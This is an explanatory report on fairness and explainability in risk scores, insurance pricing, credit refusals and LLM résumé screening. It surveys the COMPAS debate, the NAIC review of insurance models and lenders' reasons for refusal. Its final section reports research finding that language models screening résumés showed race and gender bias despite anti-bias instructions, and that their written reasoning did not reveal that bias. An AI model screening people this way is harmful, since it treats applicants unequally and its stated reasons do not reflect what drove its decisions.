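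Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as risky nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had more often rated white defendants as low risk. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people who reoffended in its two-year data, so the real rearrest rates were lower than those in the table. The mistake affects the false positive and false negative rates much less, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did.

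equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of bias. The company argued that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends, and that the scores were equally accurate for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from ProPublica's own data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated. A given score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate whatever the defendant's race. An article in the journal *Federal Probation*, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

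Both sides were measuring something that matters. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway. In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the view that COMPAS might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

### Why both standards cannot hold

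Chouldechova showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends, and the score misses a share FNR of them. It then correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. If a share PPV of all flagged people reoffend, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

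FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, and the predictions are imperfect, at least one of the error rates must differ. An invented example shows the choice:

| | Group A | Group B, same predictive value as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
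| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle column, flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more likely to be flagged if they are in group A. Flagging 80 more people in group B who will not reoffend removes that difference, as the last column shows. A judge would then have reason to take a flag less seriously if the defendant were in group B.

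Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that does not depend on a cutoff. They asked for a calibrated score whose average among reoffenders, x, is the same in both groups, and whose average among everyone else, y, is also the same in both. When a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

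p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore y = p × (1 − x + y)

With the same x and y but two different values of p, this can hold only if 1 − x + y is zero, which makes y = 0 and x = 1. Every reoffender would have to score 100% and everyone else 0%. So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies however the risk estimates are made, even if judges make them in their heads, so publishing the COMPAS formula would not have resolved the conflict.

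The mathematics requires some gap in error rates but does not fix its size. If COMPAS had kept its actual predictive values but missed 28% of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rates would have been 45% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants, a smaller gap than the 45% and 23% that ProPublica found. How much a gap hurts people depends on how courts use the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone above a cutoff. If the penalty is one year longer, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve on average two and a half months more than white defendants. If a high score instead brings extra help, the same gap might favour Black defendants.

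### Whether the score uses race

None of this shows whether race influences a COMPAS score. As in the invented loan example, a rule that doesn't use group membership can still produce unequal results. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the Broward County data to test a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. This rule plainly doesn't use race, yet its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the rule flagged Black defendants more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

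According to the paper's abstract, the age rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS. This overstates the result, since the gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large. But Rudin and colleagues cite a simple model using age and prior offences that does match COMPAS on this measure.

An explanation can therefore show which inputs affect a score, but checking whether its error rates are equal requires counting outcomes by group. Even a complete formula would not reveal that age and criminal record are proxies for race in Broward County, or that there is a problem with the outcome it predicts. ProPublica, following Northpointe's practice, counted new arrests as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

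ProPublica tested whether race mattered by fitting a statistical model to the scores. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it found Black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. But the model grouped ages into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds the same. If COMPAS scores them differently, some of the effect of being younger could look like an effect of being Black.

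Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS actually used age. The company's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which the score was a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and several subscales, such as criminal history. Only the two ages could lower the score. If the equation was right, the lowest score at each age would belong to people arrested for the first time with nothing else against them, and these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, they fell less steeply at older ages. Each extra year lowered the general recidivism score by 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.033 from 33 to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

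They subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict the remainder. Criminal history predicted it surprisingly poorly. Adding race to the inputs reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. Rudin and colleagues did not have the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use. They expected these items to correlate with race, so if the items mattered a great deal, race should have helped to predict the remainder. Only the company could confirm this. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a reply to critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker quote Northpointe's objection that the equation in its guide was only an informal description.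 Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts past arrests, whereas the reconstruction had used charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer. One disclosed detail had weakened a published finding, which supports their complaint about secrecy more than it supports their reconstruction.

Secrecy also makes individual mistakes hard to correct. A prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the wrong entry on the form but could not show that it had changed the score. In the Broward data, Rudin and colleagues found a person with 22 arrests, some for violent offences, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They suspected a data entry error but had no way to check. Comparing error rates between racial groups would not reveal such cases.

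### CORELS and the case for readable models

Rudin argues that courts have no need for secret or complicated scores. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) describes an alternative called CORELS, which Rudin developed with researchers at Berkeley and Harvard. It sorts offenders into "buckets" with similar past offenders, and produces a short list of rules. One such list predicts an arrest within two years for

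- men aged 19 or 20;
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rule predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS made correct predictions for 65% of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's test. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been correct for 55% of them. According to Rudin and colleagues, simple rules of this kind predict about as accurately as COMPAS, and the most powerful black-box methods do no better.

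If that is so, a court loses nothing by choosing the readable model. Clerks and defendants can check the arithmetic, and judges can see what the score leaves out and allow for it. COMPAS ignores the current charge, so a person accused of kidnapping with no earlier record received the lowest score. A judge who did not know this might read too much into the low score. Rudin and colleagues regard the chance to examine and challenge a calculation as itself a form of procedural fairness. A post hoc explanation would be a poor substitute, since it only approximates how the score was produced and would not have let Rodríguez recalculate it.

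People can also object to a rule they can read. The list above predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a 23-year-old man with three prior offences, and it treats young men differently from young women. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the list, and offer it as an example of a model that people can criticise.

Northpointe replied that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that defendants do not. They accepted that companies will not invest in research without some protection for their inventions, but said that academics would build such models at no cost to the courts. The criminologist Shawn Bushway objected that scores based on a criminal record ignore what people have done since, such as joining a programme that helps former prisoners find work. Rudin and colleagues largely agreed,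 and would let judges adjust for this.

*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, another invited reply, accepts that transparency matters but doubts that a simple public formula is enough. Judges use the scores to inform their decisions, but they weigh the risk of reoffending against other considerations, and no equation sets out how. Rudin and colleagues themselves describe a judge's mind as a black box, so replacing COMPAS with a readable rule would open only part of the process to inspection.

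COMPAS is also a convenient example for Rudin, because a few facts about age and past offences seem to contain most of the available information, and nothing predicts rearrest very well. Short rules match complex models here, but this is weak evidence about tasks such as reading scans or text, where a model has to find its own patterns in thousands of pixels or words.

### Explaining a rule and justifying it

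In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas raised a different difficulty, that explaining a model's rule does not justify it. A model can be inscrutable, meaning nobody can follow it, or nonintuitive, meaning people can follow it but cannot see why its rules make sense. Explanations help with inscrutability, but people who can see a rule still have to decide whether it is a good basis for a decision.

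Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually settle this by intuition, asking whether they can think of a plausible reason for an input to matter. This can catch an absurd rule, but people are good at inventing reasons, and they may also dismiss a sound statistical pattern because it is unfamiliar. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they chose the outcome the model predicts, which data they used, and which alternatives they rejected.

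The CORELS list, for example, shows exactly why a 20-year-old man is predicted to be arrested, but not whether a court may hold someone in jail for being 20 and male, or why the developers chose to predict arrests rather than convictions. Rudin and colleagues raise a similar question, whether using age is fair, and leave it open. Being able to see the rule does not settle that question, though they argue correctly that it makes the debate easier.

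### What post hoc explanations can certify

Fairwashing is one reason to doubt that a post hoc explanation can show courts and lenders whether a black box's reasoning is fair. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and conclude that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, as LIME and SHAP typically do, can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. They argue that, for any such method, some fair model and some unfair model would receive the same explanations.

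This claim is about guarantees, not about how often honest developers' explanations mislead. It means that an explanation showing no fault is weak evidence when the developer has a motive to hide something, though one that reveals an obvious fault is still useful. ProPublica's comparison was less exposed to this problem because it used scores that the county had actually issued.

Popoola and Sheppard also warn against relying on outcomes alone, since a model might approve two groups at equal rates while judging them by different criteria. They define fair explanations as ones that do not vary with group membership among people who are alike in every task-relevant input:

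P(explanation | relevant inputs, group a) = P(explanation | relevant inputs, group b)

The relevant inputs exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, so somebody must first decide which inputs are proxies. For COMPAS, that brings back the dispute over age and criminal history. The survey rates inherently interpretable models higher than post hoc methods because developers can build them to meet this condition, though a readable model does not necessarily meet it.

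Explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others, even when no one is trying to deceive. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on two types of black-box model, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. It measured fidelity, meaning how closely the simple explanatory model reproduced the black box's outputs. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the overall average. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that one cause is sparse data, because a simple approximation tends to fit badly where a model has seen few similar people.

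Such errors can hide unfair outcomes. If a black box flags 50% of one group and 30% of another, while the explanatory model flags 45% and 35%, an auditor who looks only at the explanatory model will see a gap of 10 percentage points when the real one is 20. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the discrepancy between the two gaps equals the difference between the explanatory model's average errors in the two groups, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Giving the groups more balanced weight when fitting the explanations reduced the differences in fidelity on some data sets but did not eliminate them. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend telling users how large the remaining differences in fidelity are.

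## Insurance prices and credit refusals: explanations that regulators ask for

Northpointe could keep the calculation of COMPAS scores secret, but a US insurer that wants to price car or home policies with a model usually has to describe the model to state regulators. A US lender that refuses an application has to give the applicant reasons. Regulators use explanations to check that prices are lawful, applicants use them to learn why they were refused, and the engineers who build the models use them to find and fix faults.

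### What insurers show regulators

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, has no authority over insurers, but it writes guidance that states use when they review proposed prices. Its *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers pricing models made of many decision trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on different random samples of the data. A gradient boosting machine adds trees one at a time, each concentrating on the errors that remain. One small tree is easy to read. But a tree with eight levels of splits, which the NAIC considers extremely deep, can sort customers into 256 groups, and 500 such trees would have up to 128,000 groups in total.

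The appendix ranks the information a regulator may need by how early in the review it matters:

| Level | When a regulator needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | A definition of every input and the reason for using it; at least one plot for every input; a ranking of inputs by importance |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | Predicted and actual averages compared; 5 to 10 sample records with the model's output; the effect on current customers' premiums |
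| 3 | If concerns remain | Correlations between the inputs; a way to calculate any customer's premium |
| 4 | If the concerns are serious | Inputs that the insurer considered and rejected; the inputs behind the largest premium changes |

Not every filing has to include every item. The plots may be partial dependence, accumulated local effects or SHAP plots. Insurers should also give a rational explanation of how each input relates to claims, although the NAIC does not expect them to prove causation. For example, a company that used theft data to predict wind damage would have to explain why. If it has no rational explanation, the NAIC suggests closer scrutiny.

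This could stop an absurd input from affecting customers' bills. But Selbst and Barocas's objection that people are good at inventing reasons applies here too, and the company supplying the reason wants the regulator to approve its prices.

The appendix has less on whether prices are fair to particular groups. It suggests asking what insurers did to check that outside data had no "obvious correlation to protected classes", and it tells regulators to look closely at inputs that may be proxies. States can also ask NAIC staff for a technical review of a model. But according to the draft review manual from NAIC (2025), the staff do not assess disparate impact (the harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to a protected group) or recommend accepting or rejecting a model. They leave legal compliance to each state, so a favourable technical report is little evidence that a model does not discriminate.

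### Averaging over impossible customers

A partial dependence plot varies one input while the others keep their recorded values. The NAIC warns that this assumes the input is independent of the others. Age and driving experience, for example, are not independent.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and predicts each one's yearly claims from age and years of driving. All the numbers are invented.

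| | 2 years of driving | 30 years of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 400 customers, $1,200 each | No customers |
| Age 50 | 100 customers, $700 each | 500 customers, $500 each |

The software computes the plot's value at age 20 by setting every customer's age to 20 and averaging the predictions. Half the customers have been driving for 30 years, so half of the predictions in that average are for 20-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience, which is impossible.

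The model returns a prediction for these people anyway, and the figure depends on how its splits happen to be arranged. Consider two simple trees:

- Tree 1 splits customers by experience first. It predicts $500 for anyone with 30 years of driving, and separates only the others by age.
- Tree 2 splits customers by age first. It predicts $1,200 for anyone aged 20, and separates only the others by experience.

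Both trees make the same prediction for every real customer, so testing their accuracy on real customers could not tell them apart. Their plots are different:

PD(age = 20) for tree 1 = 0.5 × 1,200 + 0.5 × 500 = 850

PD(age = 20) for tree 2 = 0.5 × 1,200 + 0.5 × 1,200 = 1,200

PD(age = 50) for both = 0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 500 = 600

In the first plot, being 20 instead of 50 adds $250 to predicted claims, and in the second it adds $600. Among the insurer's actual customers, predicted claims average $1,200 for 20-year-olds and $533 for 50-year-olds, a gap of $667. Part of this gap comes from driving experience, and among customers with two years of driving, the only group that includes both ages, the gap is $500. A regulator who saw only the first plot would think age mattered half as much as it does, even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

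The NAIC puts the table of correlations at Level 3, partly because high correlation causes fewer problems for trees than for the weighted-sum models that insurers traditionally use. This is true of fitting the model, because a tree splits on one input at a time, but plots of highly correlated inputs can mislead for trees too. A regulator could finish a review at Level 2 without seeing the table that shows which Level 1 plots to distrust, so it would make more sense to ask for the table and the plots together.

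An accumulated local effects plot rarely creates customers as strange as the ones above, because it moves each customer only a short distance, say from age 49 to 50, and adds up the small changes. SHAP plots may have the same weakness as partial dependence, because SHAP software commonly assumes independent inputs too. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each customer instead of one average line. For tree 1, the lines for people with two years of driving fall from $1,200 at age 20 to $700 at age 50, while the lines for people with 30 years stay flat at $500. A reviewer would see that the average combines two very different patterns, but would still have to notice that no real customer matches the left end of the flat lines.

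### Comparing real customers

Insurers may also have a reason to mislead. Huang and Hooker, an actuarial researcher and a statistician, reported in 2026 that a model's partial dependence plots can be made to look neutral on a characteristic such as age with almost no change to its predictions for real customers. They conclude that a neutral-looking plot is at best a starting point, not evidence of fair decisions. UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI*, which covers the same research, reports that the team demonstrated the problem on car insurance claims and on data about criminal offenders. The researchers advise against using these plots to show that a model does not discriminate, especially when the people who supply the plots and the people who rely on them have opposing interests, as insurers and regulators often do.

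Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's outputs for defined groups of real customers, such as people in an age band or area. In the invented example, that comparison gives $1,200 and $533 for both trees. It requires no plot or knowledge of how the trees work.

A price gap between groups may reflect a real difference in risk, since young drivers, for example, do have more accidents. US regulators look for rates that are "excessive, inadequate, and/or unfairly discriminatory", and unfair discrimination here largely concerns whether prices follow expected costs. The NAIC notes that some states may object when an insurer softens a premium increase, if doing so weakens the connection with expected losses. Regulators therefore need to compare predictions with actual claims. If a model predicts average claims of $800 in each of two districts, and the real averages are $800 and $600, people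 in the second district are paying for claims they do not make. The Level 2 comparison of predicted and actual averages could reveal this if the insurer breaks it down by district. A comparison by race is harder because insurers generally do not record their customers' race, so someone would have to estimate it.

For this kind of evidence, access to the model is probably more useful than any plot. The NAIC wants documentation complete enough to reproduce the rate for any hypothetical customer, for example as a full set of tree diagrams or if-else statements. A regulator could then run its own comparisons instead of relying on the insurer's choice of plots. The NAIC concedes that regulators may not be able to get all the input data, particularly for models that use credit records or data on how people drive. Huang and Hooker's team also prefers that insurers use readable models, such as the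 additive kind in the pneumonia project, where these perform as well as black boxes.

Regulators have meanwhile been preparing broader questions about insurers' use of AI. NAIC minutes from August 2026 describe a 12-state pilot of its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional exhibits that examiners can use to ask about an insurer's models, data and governance. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that, under the version prepared for a vote in November, examiners are to request documents that corroborate what managers say. They may also leave out some predictive models, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. The drafters intended this exception for static, transparent models such as fixed formulas. If a state applied it to a large collection of decision trees, its oversight of that model would depend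 heavily on the plots in the filing.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before they used machine learning. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab with Stanford researchers, summarises the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to disclose their principal reasons for denying credit or offering worse terms. The regulations discourage giving more than four reasons and do not prescribe a method for finding them. Lenders need not describe their decision rule or say whether the applicant's value for an input was too high or too low. The notices are meant to prevent discrimination, help people correct mistakes in their credit reports, and teach them about managing their finances.

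The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The three major changes listed in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not the duty to give reasons.

To explain a refusal, a lender usually identifies the inputs that counted most against the applicant, then translates them into standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". These phrases are easier to understand than the names of a model's inputs, and they reveal less about how the lender judges risk. But much detail can be lost if a model has a thousand inputs and the notice to the applicant has room for four reasons. Some reasons don't come from the model, for example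 when a lender refuses everyone with a recorded bankruptcy.

The first step depends on the lender's choice of baseline, which applicants never see. An input can only count against someone relative to a baseline, and US guidance lets lenders use either the average for all applicants or the applicants who only just passed. The invented loan model from earlier in the report shows how much this choice can matter. In that model, an applicant with a low income and a debt scores 10, and the lender approves scores of 50 or more.

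| Baseline | Baseline score | Lost because of income | Lost because of debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 55 | 27.5 | 17.5 | Income |
| Applicant who just passes (low income, no debt) | 50 | 0 | 40 | Debt |

Both answers are correct calculations about the same model and the same person, so a lender could send either one. The second is probably more useful, because paying off a debt is often easier than moving into a higher income bracket.

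Reasons that come from a post hoc method may also be wrong. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders that they had to validate the accuracy of methods that approximate a complex model, but did not say how.

European law approaches the same problem through data protection. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the customer's case (C-203/22) that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company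 claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance as high-risk, but not systems that price car insurance.

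*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act mainly regulates the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Providers must make a high-risk system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and deployers must tell people when such a system is involved in a decision about them. The Act sets few concrete technical requirements, and Hummel and colleagues say explanation methods alone cannot satisfy it. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and the timetable for high-risk systems has been changing. A refused applicant can therefore rely with more confidence on the data protection ruling, which interprets a law that already applies.

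### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Blattner and Spiess tested whether tools on the market can find the reasons such laws require. Seven companies took part, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, and Blattner and Spiess added their own versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input among applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. The published results do not show which company made which tool.

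Every company analysed the same set of models, trained on credit bureau records of US consumers from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so the researchers could not check the tools' explanations directly. They measured fidelity with two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who resembled a refused applicant on the inputs the tool had named, and checked whether the model would refuse them too. If the tool named missed payments and a short credit history, the model should also refuse most applicants with similar records. In the second, they improved the named inputs and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They compared this with the fall from improving randomly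 chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

Some tools did well on both tests for both simple and complex models, while others did no better than choosing inputs at random. All the successful tools used a version of SHAP and picked the inputs with the largest positive scores, the ones that raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP scores by size, ignoring their sign, worked for simple models but did poorly on complex ones.

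Suppose an applicant's long credit history lowers the predicted risk by 12 points, while missed payments raise it by 8 and high card balances by 5. A ranking that ignores the sign puts the long credit history first among the reasons for refusal, although it counted in the applicant's favour. Rankings that ignore the sign and rankings that keep it are both called SHAP, so a regulator who learns only that a lender uses SHAP does not know whether its notices are accurate.

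The good tools often identified somewhat different inputs for the same person, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might select payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both would come under "mortgage delinquency". These differences may not matter for a notice written in broad phrases.

The results were less encouraging about what applicants could do next. The researchers asked the companies for changes that might plausibly win approval within a year. For complex models, the changes suggested by even the best tools often failed to reverse the refusal unless the applicant altered a great many things or made impractically large improvements. A model with hundreds of inputs gives each one little weight, so improving two or three barely moves the score. Changing whole groups of related inputs together was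 a more plausible way to win approval.

This is a problem for the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice proposed. A lender with a complex model might truthfully tell an applicant that no single change to their data would have changed the result. The applicant would then know how the model behaved but have little idea what to do about it. At present, if the lender has chosen its tool well, a refused applicant can get reasons that are accurate in a limited sense, but cannot count on useful advice.

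Blattner and Spiess had to disguise the names of some inputs as a condition of using the data, so they could not test how lenders turn inputs into the phrases on a notice. Their tests therefore cover only the first of the two steps. They also note that their models had been tested and revised far less than the models lenders use. They compared tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks, so "high fidelity" in their study means better than the alternatives and does not guarantee that a tool found the most important reasons.

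### Finding a disparity and reducing it

Lenders have also used explanations to make their models fairer. US regulators traditionally expected a lender to check whether its model put a protected group at a disadvantage and, if it did, to look for a less discriminatory alternative that predicted repayment about as well. Lenders usually found the inputs that contributed most to that disadvantage and dropped or altered them.

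The first check compares a model's results across groups, which doesn't require explaining how the model works. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.7. A second measure, the standardised mean difference, divides the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a 15-point gap gives a value of 0.5.

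Lenders can also use explanations to find the source of a disparity between groups, and Blattner and Spiess found that some tools again worked for this purpose. When they equalised the distribution of the inputs that these tools identified, the disparity shrank considerably. Other tools again did no better than choosing inputs at random. Some tools could also account for much of the change in a model's predictions when the researchers applied it to data from a different period, which helps engineers who need to know why a model has started behaving differently. Of the three uses, the better tools serve diagnosis by engineers best.

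Knowing the source of a disparity turned out to be little help in reducing it. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, compares the alternative models that the participants proposed. Two proposals dropped the inputs most closely related to the disparities, which made the models' predictions significantly worse without making the models significantly fairer.

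As with the asthma input, the likely reason is that a model retrained without income can recover some of the same information from rent, card limits and the size of past loans. The disparity remains, while the predictions lose whatever income alone had contributed. The tools had described the old model correctly, but retraining without income produced a different model.

The more automated methods did not depend on naming a culprit. The researchers built one that included the disparity in the training objective:

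choose the model that minimises: prediction error + λ × disparity

Here the disparity is a version of the standardised mean difference. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ trades accuracy for a smaller disparity, so the researchers trained models with different values of λ to give a lender a range to choose from. A second method combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which another model predicts an applicant's group from the credit model's output, and training penalises the credit model when the predictions are correct. In a third method, the researchers trained models with many combinations of inputs and training settings, without using any information about protected groups, and left a separate compliance team to compare the results.

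These methods reduced disparities with much less loss of accuracy, and they kept working on new data with a different mix of applicants. Which method was best depended on the type of model and the measure of disparity. Blattner and colleagues think the methods did better because they could adjust many inputs at once and took fairness into account from the start. Someone still has to choose a model from the menu and decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity, and an explanation of the chosen model might help others challenge that decision.

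The complex models in this study were also generally more accurate than the simple ones and had smaller disparities. Unlike a court choosing a short rule over COMPAS, a lender with hundreds of inputs may therefore face a trade-off between a model that people can read and one that treats groups more equally. However, the study did not assess the benefits of being able to read a model or include additive models like the one for pneumonia, so it is not a fair test of readable models.

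An automated search takes work and may reduce accuracy somewhat, so lenders' interest in it depends partly on the law. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims of disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation has included this position, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

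Model explanations are not well suited to finding that. A SHAP score may show that postcode lowered an applicant's chances, but it cannot show why the lender decided to use postcodes. The change may also make lenders wary of search methods that use applicants' race during training, even to narrow a gap. Participants in the FinRegLab study already disagreed about whether the law permits this.

State officials can still examine many lenders. Goodman, Banks and Dugas (2026), in *Key Themes In State Bank Supervisors' AI Exam Framework*, report that in September the association of state bank supervisors released a framework for examining lenders' use of AI. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the question as unsettled. A lender that stopped looking for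 less discriminatory models could therefore still have to defend its results.

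## Screening job applicants with language models

Recruitment platforms use language models, neural networks trained to continue text, to sort job applicants. A lender can see which inputs its credit model uses and try dropping one, but a language model processes a whole résumé instead of a list of separate inputs. The applicant's name, pronouns, college and hobbies may all carry information about race or gender. The easiest safeguard is to forbid discrimination in the prompt, the written instructions given to the model with the résumé.

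Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions work and then tried editing the models' activations instead.

### The same résumé with different names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology and made four versions of each, identical except for names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They asked a model whether to interview each candidate and compared the groups' interview rates. Because the qualifications are the same, a consistent gap can only come from the names and pronouns. Researchers have long tested human employers the same way, by sending them matched applications.

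The study covered eight models. Four were commercial: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The other four were open models, whose parameters anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B (12B means 12 billion parameters). Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The other two explicitly prohibited both favouring and disfavouring a disadvantaged group.

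In simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 2 percentage points or less for all seven models in that test. GPT-4o, however, favoured women by nearly 4 points.

Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, its culture as described on its careers page, and the job's location. With details from Meta, the race gap rose to 12 points for Mistral, 10 for the smaller Gemma-3, and between 7 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and GPT-4o. It was 4 points for the larger Gemma-3 and 2 for Gemma-2. Under a single instruction, the gap reached 15 points.

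Wherever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the bias remained about as large when they deleted those passages. They also found the bias with details from General Motors and Palantir, so the cause is still unclear.

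Other researchers have since found bias in the same direction. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumé data, including three not previously tested on it, and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and of applicants with Black-sounding names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a bias in favour of women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés. The bias persisted when the prompt included an instruction to disregard name and gender.

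### Why the written reasoning did not reveal the bias

An employer might ask the model to explain each decision in order to catch such a bias. When Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the race gap almost disappeared for Gemini and shrank for GPT-4o. But when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Gemini's gap returned to 7 points.

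When a model accepts few people, a small gap in percentage points can hide a large relative difference. Under one instruction in this selective test, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of white applicants and 12.6% of Black applicants. The gap is only 6.3 points, but white applicants were half as likely to be accepted, an adverse impact ratio of 0.5.

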